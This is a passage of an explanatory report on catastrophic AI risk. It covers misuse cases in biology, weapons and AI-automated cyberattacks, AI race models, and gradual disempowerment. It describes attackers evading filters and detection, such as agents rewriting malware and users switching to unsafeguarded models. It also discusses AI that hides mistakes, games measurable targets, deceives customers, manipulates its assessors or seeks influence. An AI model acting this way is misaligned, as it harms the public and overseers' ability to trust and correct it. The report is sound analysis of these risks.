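Frontier developers also have to judge how dangerous their models are before each release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's 2025 models tested well below the threshold at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Their safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

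Anthropic says the evidence is no longer certain for its current models and it cannot give the same assurance. As a precaution, it has restricted a wide range of biological questions on recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5. It has not established that these models would make a trained attacker more likely to succeed.

The report also describes five cases from 2026 in which scientists used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for research that could support biological weapons. Several had links to state programmes. In one, Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application for work that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this researcher to weak models, and Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. A third user had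 a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposed research, on relatives of the smallpox virus, could help someone weaken such a virus or make it more dangerous.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversary states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases fit the expectation that AI would mainly save states time. They also show a limit of one company's safeguards, because the platform behind the chikungunya request began using a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

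### Armed groups and weapons makers

The same investigators found six groups or individuals who used Claude to develop conventional weapons software or support weapons programmes. The most serious case involved a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, one with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic does not name the organisation, but The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says the context makes clear it was the Iran-backed Houthi militia.

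The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The cell test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. There is no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service. Anthropic closed the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

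In another case, freelance developers in Russia wrote software for a swarm of explosive drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded parts of it onto circuit boards. Anthropic does not think they were a state body, although they claimed to have government funding.

Both groups already had expertise and access to hardware, and AI supplied some of the engineering labour they lacked. This could make armed groups more dangerous, but a catastrophic attack with such weapons would need an industrial base, which software does not supply.

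### Cyberattacks with real victims

Computer crime provides many more cases. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, listed 289 published reports of attacks with stated or suspected AI use as of 17 November 2026. It dates 5 of them to 2023, 27 to 2024, 80 to 2025 and 177 to 2026. AI's role has also grown. According to the reports, AI carried out part of the attack work in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases.

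Some of this growth may come from greater attention, since the tracker counts reports rather than attacks. It grades the evidence of AI use as confirmed in only 146 cases, and two or more independent publishers reported the attack in only 57.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 the company had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but AI agents did much of the work in between. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the group's malware, its AI agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Defenders normally slow attackers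 down and raise their costs by learning to recognise their tools, and automated rewriting could remove much of that advantage.

Free software has helped the method spread. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns about a program that connects to outside AI models and turns a goal written in plain language into the steps of an intrusion. Its developer said it was for authorised security tests, but attackers have used it since at least August 2026. They most often connected it to a cheap Chinese model with no observable safeguards against this use. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. In South Korea, criminals used the program to steal about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate.

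The FBI says that one such attack, on customers of a backup service, "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning other organisations' accounts, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that these were attempts to sign in, not confirmed breaches. AI lets attackers make attempts with very little effort, so the number of targets can grow much faster than the damage.

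With AI, one person can now attempt a very large number of attacks. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes an operator who targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries and took medical and personal data from universities and emergency services. The security company Acronis traced the operator after finding a badly configured server. Commercial AI models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for or exploit weaknesses, which hindered the campaign but did not stop it, so the operator turned to weaker models running locally.

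It is harder to establish how much harm AI added in these cases. Acronis believes the campaign would previously have needed a full team, and Anthropic makes similar judgements about its own cases. These are informed opinions, but no experiment compared the attackers with similar criminals who had no AI. Extortion gangs were also breaking into large companies before they had these tools.

Investigators sometimes have to infer that attackers used AI. After a ransomware attack on British schools in September 2026 encrypted 37 machines, the security company Bitdefender concluded that an AI agent had carried out part of it. One clue was that a completely rewritten command arrived as quickly as minor corrections had, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*.

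Surveys of victims are even less reliable. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reports that 84 per cent of ransomware victims polled by the security company Semperis said attackers had used AI. Victims often cannot know which tools an attacker used, and a security company has a commercial interest in the answer.

Defenders use AI too, and they can now find flaws faster than they can repair them. Infobae's *Hoy el peligro real de la IA no es Terminator* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had found 6,157 flaws in open-source software, and that by 2 October the company knew of repairs to only 516. This backlog weakens the hope that defenders could use AI to remove every weakness. But not every unrepaired flaw leads to an attack, and Google had seen attacks on only a small proportion of the flaws made public between January and August.

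Hospitals and clinics are among the victims, which brings computer crime closer to physical harm. Infobae reports that the security company CrowdStrike found an attacker had used AI agents to enter the systems of at least 15 Argentine health organisations. The attacker took patient records from at least one of them, which is a serious breach of privacy but not evidence that anyone's treatment failed.

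### The largest harm so far

The most physically destructive cyberattack of autumn 2026 may not have involved AI. On 11 October hackers overrode the temperature controls of commercial refrigerators across France. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports 700 targeted sites, at least 15 fires and, by one supermarket owner's estimate, costs that could reach tens of millions of euros. A second wave in November affected refrigerators at French blood banks, and staff had to move some of the blood. The French government blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026), the hackers also targeted several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects".

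The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Iran had used a Chinese AI model in the refrigerator attacks, but he offered no evidence (Freedom Bunker, *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems*, 2026). Security experts thought the attacks looked easy, and several of the refrigeration units were obsolete or ran outdated software. People also suspected AI when a series of outages hit American banks, air traffic and government systems in November, just as the FBI issued its warning about ARTEX. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the outages to ARTEX.

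Where AI's role is better documented, the largest harms are data thefts. Anthropic attributes several to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. AI agents did nearly all of the work in a related operation that extracted about 200 organisations' data through a shared software supplier.

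None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone, so even the worst of them is very far from a catastrophe. Even if AI had caused all the damage to French refrigerators, the total would be at most about a thousandth of the $100 billion that qualifies as a catastrophe under some definitions, even without deaths. The hundreds of recorded cyberattacks are some evidence that this kind of crime does not easily lead to mass death. They are a poor guide to biological weapons, because a first successful release could cause an epidemic without smaller attacks beforehand.

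## How can competition cause a catastrophe that nobody intends?

Competition can make a disaster more likely even if every company and government involved wants to avoid it. A company that beats its rivals to a valuable product keeps most of the profit, but outsiders bear most of the harm if the product is dangerous. Each rival therefore has a reason to take risks, even though all of them would be better off if none did.

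### Two companies in a race

In an invented example, two companies are competing to develop an AI system worth 100 in total. Each can either be careful or hurry by skipping safety tests. If both are careful, they split the value equally, and there is a 2 per cent risk of a disaster that destroys it, so each can expect 49. If only one hurries, it wins the full value 80 per cent of the time, but the risk of disaster rises to 10 per cent, so it can expect 72 (80 × 0.9) and its careful rival 18. If both hurry, they split the value equally at a 20 per cent risk, so each can expect 40.

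| A company's expected gain | Its rival is careful | Its rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 49 | 18 |
| It hurries | 72 | 40 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. It gets 72 instead of 49 if the rival doesn't hurry, and 40 instead of 18 if the rival does. Both companies therefore hurry and end up with 40, although both would prefer 49, and the risk of disaster is ten times what it would have been if neither had hurried. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

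So far, the companies lose only the prize in a disaster. Suppose each also loses an amount *L*, for example through lawsuits and lost customers. If the rival is careful, a company that hurries gains 23 but adds 8 percentage points to the risk. Hurrying is no longer worthwhile once 0.08 × *L* exceeds 23, or when *L* is above about 290. Mutual care is therefore stable only if each company expects a disaster to bring additional losses of nearly three times the value of the prize.

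One company that stayed careful would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, but could not bring it down to 2 per cent alone. The danger is therefore only partly structural under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test, which measures how much one agent's behaviour matters. A single company's behaviour would usually matter less in a race with many competitors.

### More teams, more hostility and more information

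*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

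A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher *µ* is, the more ability decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting safety.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the cost balance when

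*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows, and rises as ability plays a greater role.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 3, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

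| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 teams, moderate enmity | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| 2 teams, maximum enmity (*e* = 1) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 teams, maximum enmity | 40% | 50% | 54% |

The authors were surprised to find that teams can take more risks when they know about each other's progress. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing about its rivals can only guess whether a shortcut would change the result. This complicates the case for openness between competitors, although secrecy can also make it harder for them to trust one another and reach agreements.

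However, extra teams make the race safer if capability matters enough and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *µ* = 6 and moderate enmity, the risk is about 2 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. When both *µ* and enmity are low, teams that know everyone's capability can also be safer than teams that know only their own.

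Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real AI developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome, that safety work always slows a team down and that the teams make no agreements. It also leaves out everyone outside the race. It is still useful because it shows that disaster can be likely even when every team dislikes it and judges its own interests correctly.

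### A process that continues without any one company

The race in this model ends when somebody wins, but *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a process that needs no winner. "Multipolar" means that there are several powerful actors and none controls the others. The essay contains early versions of the production web, the network of automated companies that Critch later described with Russell.

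In one version, companies use AI to replace managers, and those that keep human managers fall behind. In another, AI replaces engineers first and managers later. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on the companies' activities. But some countries adopt looser rules to attract the automated companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries must relax their rules or lose influence. In every version, the companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

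Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it tends towards the same outcome whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In the economy, if a cautious company stops automating, its customers move to cheaper competitors and automation continues. Critch concludes that correcting or closing individual companies would not be enough, and that governments or companies would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

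The process can go this far only if human decisions slow companies down so much that removing humans brings a real advantage, and if regulators fail in every country that matters. It is harder to accept that the process would end with people dying, because the companies' owners also need food and air. An AI manager that did what the owners wanted would presumably protect the supply or at least warn them. Keeping people alive might also take only a small share of such a productive economy's output.

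Boards could lose control through many small concessions. A board might tell its AI manager to stop consulting the board because consultation wastes time, and every other board might do the same, even if they all wished they could slow down together. But by the end, the AI systems would be pursuing goals that their owners did not share, and Critch describes the companies' objectives as misaligned with human survival. Such a catastrophe would therefore require misalignment as well as competition, so counting all of it as structural risk would overstate that category.

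### Selection for harmful traits

Competition might also produce the misalignment. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three, because companies adapt models for different purposes, build new systems from old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

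Hendrycks argues that this process will favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. For example, a company could tell its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The competitor's AI has more options and will sometimes earn more. A company is also more likely to keep an AI that is so involved in its daily work that switching it off would cause chaos.

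Even a small advantage can make a rare trait common. If 1 per cent of AI systems have a certain trait, and companies copy those systems 10 per cent faster in each generation than the rest, about half of all systems will have the trait after 48 generations. AI generations could be very short, so this might not take long. If companies instead copied those systems 10 per cent more slowly, fewer than one in 10,000 would have the trait after the same number of generations. Whether a trait spreads therefore depends on what buyers and developers reward.

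Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development may be closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. Breeders can produce docile animals because they choose which ones reproduce. AI companies also plan ahead, and they might select for obedience and against aggression even in a ruthless market. Boudry still accepts that Darwinian selection can work on software. In his 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he calls it a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, "in silico just as well as in carbon".

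The comparison with domestication works best for traits that buyers can see and dislike. A breeder knows when a dog bites, but a company may not notice that its AI hides mistakes. Hendrycks points out that a system can spread merely by appearing useful. Companies may also tolerate a trait that harms strangers, as long as it earns them money. People would lose much of their influence over AI traits if AI systems began to design their successors.

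Selfishness in this sense need not be catastrophic. Hendrycks applies the word even to an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, and Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AI. Many such systems could spread without killing anyone. In this argument, selfish systems lead to catastrophe only if they also become so capable that people can no longer control or remove them. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination between countries and companies could stop the selection.

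### Pressure to strike first

Competition between states could kill millions without any AI system escaping control. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate, and a formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how quickly it weakens as a first strike becomes more likely to succeed. Let *π* be the probability that a first strike succeeds, *V* the benefit if it does, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of acting. A strike pays only if

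*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, both invented values, the benefit would have to exceed 9,100 when the chance of success is 10 per cent, but only about 122 when it is 90 per cent. For a frightened government, the benefit includes not being attacked first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered AI that could find hidden submarines and missiles, which would increase *π*.

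*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes other ways AI could weaken deterrence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of mental work.) Autonomous weapons could attack nuclear forces or their command systems very quickly. Deterrence may be undermined even if a country only believes that an enemy could find and destroy its weapons. Governments would then have to take ambiguous warnings more seriously and would have less time to check them or call the other side.

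Shorter decision times could in turn lead governments to delegate more to machines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this delegation might extend to decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Several nations have given assurances that seem to rule this out, but the paper questions how far they can be relied on for all nuclear powers. It also cites the argument that an AI programmed to expect rational behaviour might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that American and Soviet officials avoided.

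Delegation may also offer a strategic advantage. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. An enemy has more reason to believe a threat that is hard to withdraw, but reduced human control also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

Critch's "flash war" scenario shows how bad such an error could be. Two countries use AI to watch each other's arsenals, and each sets its system to retaliate with its country's entire arsenal. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The result could be the same if officers made the decision but had orders to retaliate whenever the system reported an attack. More reliable software would reduce the danger, but the malfunction is so deadly only because each country deters the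 other by threatening to annihilate it. Critch therefore considers the war both an accident and a result of the relationship between the countries.

The race to build AGI could become a reason for war. If a government believes that the winner will be able to dominate every other country, it may attack a rival's data centres before the rival finishes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal, known as mutual assured AI malfunction, that would turn this threat into a deterrent. Each state would know that others would sabotage any project that went too far, which might slow the race. But if better security made covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, missile strikes would be the only way left to stop a project, and a government might launch them because it misjudged what a data centre was doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether this arrangement or an open race would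 carry the greater risk of nuclear war.

These arguments are mostly theoretical, and AI could also make crises safer, for instance by judging evidence more reliably than frightened officials do. Still, nuclear war is the clearest way competition could kill enough people to count as a catastrophe, because the weapons already exist and the argument doesn't require AI systems to have goals of their own.

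### Would companies and states hold back?

**Companies bear some of the cost of a disaster.** They can lose customers, lawsuits and their licence to operate. Buyers will also pay for safety that protects them, so competition can raise standards, and Critch notes that there are historical precedents for a race to the top. These incentives give companies a good reason to fix ordinary defects, but they are less effective against catastrophes, which mostly harm people who never bought the product. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so it has no extra financial incentive to prevent disasters larger than one that would bankrupt it. Executives and their families would be among the victims of an existential catastrophe, which gives executives a powerful reason to be careful, but only if they believe the danger is real.

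**Being first may not be decisive.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI may improve in many small steps, none large enough to let the leader dominate a rival one step behind. A much longer lead might allow that, but rivals could prevent it by stealing the leader's model, training their own systems on its answers or sabotaging the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level 5 means protection against the most determined attacks by powerful states. AI that rapidly improved itself could create a longer lead, but would also make it harder for the leader to stay in control.

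This weakens the case for a government to accept almost any risk to win a race, but a much smaller advantage is enough to make ordinary commercial competitors hurry. In the two-company example, both companies keep hurrying as long as hurrying alone raises a company's chance of winning from 50 per cent to at least 56 per cent, because hurrying is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

**States have limited dangerous technologies before.** Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries that didn't join, which made staying out costly. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles, even though strong defences might have given either side an advantage by weakening the other's ability to retaliate.

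Neither agreement is a close parallel. Industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a country that gives up advanced AI may have nothing to replace it. Satellites could observe missile defences, but software is easier to hide. The United States also withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002, so an agreement of this kind may last only as long as both sides want it. Verification is most likely to work if training frontier models continues to require large data centres, which are relatively easy to monitor. More efficient training methods could remove that requirement.

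Some researchers are more optimistic about the nuclear precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers nuclear policy a satisfactory template for AI arms control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states would want guarantees that a rival's AI projects will not undermine their own nuclear deterrents, even if the overall balance of power shifts. Such a guarantee might be easier to negotiate than a halt to AI development, because it addresses the fear of losing a deterrent, which could lead to a first strike.

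### Is racing in anyone's interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that racing to AGI is a mistake even for a purely selfish state. They start with the view they reject, on which AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds:

| A state's payoff | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
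| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the added risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| If winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. Mutual racing is worth less because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, where a catastrophe means at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. If competition makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and less chance to stop when a test shows that a system is dangerous. Even perfectly obedient AI would not remove the risk of preventive war, or of a ruler using AI to dominate the world.

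With the final payoffs, a state does best to hold back if its rival does too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma because neither state gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. But mutual racing is still stable, since a state that is sure its rival will race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

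The disagreement is therefore about whether one state's restraint can change what its rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that a player cannot change the likelihood of a global catastrophe by waiting, so even a terrible shared danger gives it little reason to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a state makes its rival substantially less likely to race by holding back, and may persuade its rival to race by racing itself.

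In 2025, they did not believe that a true race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. This can change within a few years. If it does, restraint will depend much more on whether states can check that their rivals are also holding back.

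## How could dependence on AI across the economy and the state become catastrophic?

Even if developers stopped racing one another, companies and governments would keep replacing people with AI wherever it did the work better or more cheaply. The resulting dependence could become catastrophic in two ways. People could lose their influence over the economy and the state over years or decades, which is called gradual disempowerment. A fault in one widely used model could also disable many institutions within hours.

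### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the slow route to catastrophe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they think it may matter more that the systems cannot run without people. Anyone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want an income, and customers have money because they work too. Every large economy has depended on people in this way, so the effects are easy to overlook.

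AI could remove it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work the machines could not do. An AI that outperformed people at nearly every mental task would leave them much less work to move on to. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of a hammer manufacturer who likes the staff but has to replace them with machines to keep up with a competitor. People may become less able to compete even before AI can do their jobs well, because students and employers stop paying for training in skills they expect machines to take over.

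States, including dictatorships, depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. According to historical research cited by Kulveit and colleagues, this need encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Autonomous weapons would reduce a dictator's need for willing soldiers, and an automated economy would supply revenue without the cooperation of millions of workers.

The closest existing comparison to a state that depends on AI is one that depends on oil revenue. Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes. Norway is one exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that established institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway's government still needs its citizens' labor, which a fully automated state would not.

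Culture's dependence on people limits how harmful an idea can become. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them. AI systems can already write essays and songs, and could eventually pass ideas to one another without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small early case. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, where they became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour even in another company's model. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because AI models could reproduce it easily.

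### When wages fall from 60 to 10 per cent of income

Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Suppose that in an invented country with a total income of 1,000, the workers' share falls from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. The government takes 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of income from capital, such as profits and rent. Workers spend 90 per cent of their after-tax income, and owners of capital spend 40 per cent of theirs. For simplicity, workers own no capital and total income does not change.

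| | Wages are 60% of income | Wages are 10% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 100 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 900 |
| Tax revenue | 240 | 165 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 75% | 18% |
| Consumer spending | 514 | 369 |
| Workers' share of consumer spending | 74% | 17% |
| Share of output at stake if a quarter of workers strike | 15% | 2.5% |

Tax revenue falls by almost a third. The government could restore it by raising the tax on capital from 15 to about 23 per cent, but it would then get seven-eighths of its revenue from owners of capital. This would give it a strong financial reason to keep AI companies in the country and a much weaker one to keep workers healthy and educated.

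Consumer spending falls by 28 per cent. If the government spends what it collects and there is no foreign trade, investment has to rise from 246 to 466 to keep total demand the same. Businesses would sell less to households and more to one another, for example by building data centres. Workers' preferences would have much less effect on what shops sell.

The last row of the table uses wages as a rough measure of what workers contribute. This measure understates the power of some groups, since a few hundred electricians or dockers can halt production worth far more than their pay. They can do this because nobody can replace them quickly. If AI could do their work at short notice, a strike would lose most of its force even while wages in general stayed high.

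This could happen without people becoming poor. If workers' share of income fell from 60 to 10 per cent while AI made the economy ten times as large, their total income would still rise by two thirds. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because automated businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because companies stop maintaining the supply chains they need. Only the absolute form would lead directly to mass death, but either could be an existential catastrophe if permanent.

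### Why the losses could reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI profits to replace lost wages with a government income for everyone would move the problem into politics. Citizens would depend for their living on a government that needed very little from them. Similarly, a state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read. More direct democracy would give voters more control over the state, but would also make it more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate public opinion. Companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

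Dependence on AI could become catastrophic without anyone intending it. A company automates to cut costs, a ministry automates to work faster, and a lonely person prefers an AI companion. Each AI system might do exactly what its operator asks, and none would need to seize power. The risk is structural because if one company or ministry refused to automate, the others would continue.

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent because it would remove the usual means of recovery. Past governments that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed, partly because they needed those people to function. A government with automated police could also predict a protest and stop it before it grew. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts dependence as catastrophic only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. By this standard,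 a country could leave most decisions to AI without a catastrophe, as long as its people could still change the system's objectives and take back authority.

The claim of permanence is the hardest part of the argument to test. Many countries have recovered from dictatorship, but all of them needed human workers and soldiers, so their recoveries are weak evidence about a society that needs neither. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene. They suggest measuring how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue progressively. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would try to evade them and countries without them might grow richer.

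### Accumulated damage and misleading targets

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route, accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with decisive risk, an abrupt event such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. According to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), her "perfect storm" scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

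For instance, a country where people have savings and trust in official information might survive a cyberattack on its banks, but the same attack could cause panic and violence in a country where people have neither. Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore includes misuse as well as structural causes. It also ends differently from Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which the economy may keep growing while people lose control of it.

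Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explains in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) how people could lose control while every official figure improved. He argues that AI will become much better at easily measured goals than at hard-to-measure ones. Police want less crime, but it is easier to train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes. At first it might do so by preventing burglaries. A more capable system could discourage complaints or hide failures instead, if that were easier. Likewise, a company's AI might increase profits by deceiving customers and influencing regulators instead of making better products.

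People would notice the early problems and choose better measures or forbid particular tricks. Christiano expects such corrections to become harder as more of the economy depends on these systems and as they become better at manipulating the people who assess them. Kulveit and colleagues quote his description of the result as "a slow-rolling catastrophe". It requires AI to pursue something other than what people really want, so it is partly a problem of misalignment. It doesn't require a malicious user or an AI that plans a takeover, though the second part of Christiano's account concerns systems that seek influence.

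### Would owners, voters and AI advisers keep control?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If nobody earned wages, all income would go to the people who owned capital, and they could have AI invest for them. Even if AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to citizens. Human owners would also still influence what companies and artists produced, because they would be the main buyers.

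Davidson also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control. Honest and extremely capable AI advisers could warn them, and a group that small should be able to agree on a response. He grants that power might become extremely concentrated, but some people would still be in charge.

The paper's response is that ownership is less secure than it seems. The state has to enforce it, and while someone who loses their savings today can still earn a living, they would have nothing to fall back on if wages had disappeared. Owners may also miss out on new wealth. David Duvenaud, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, gives the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but gained little of the wealth that followed. Future owners might do better if their AI advisers were as capable as anyone else's, but that would protect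 only people who had something to invest.

Duvenaud also compares human owners to kings who became figureheads. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, expects political remedies to work because people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and governments can redistribute the income it generates. Kulveit and colleagues counter that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. But people can rely on advice without losing control. Davidson argues that well-aligned AI could give people more effective control over events, much as a good lawyer helps a client. He thinks failing to hand decisions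 to such systems could be a grave mistake.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on whom the AI serves. A government's AI system might detect that citizens were losing influence and still refuse to help them weaken that government. Leaders could also understand the danger and accept it, perhaps settling for a hundred years of wealth and power before AI took over their domain. Each leader who took such a deal would put pressure on rivals to do the same. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains.

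Davidson expects people to understand gradual disempowerment better as it unfolds, and to have powerful AI to help them correct it. He therefore sees less need to work on it now than on an AI takeover, which might happen too suddenly for people to respond. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up to the paper, lists wanting to leave the problem to future AI as one way people avoid the argument. Waiting is riskier if influence is hard to regain. In the wage example, workers have six times as much power to disrupt output at the beginning as at the end, so the best time for them to resist is before most of them have felt any loss.

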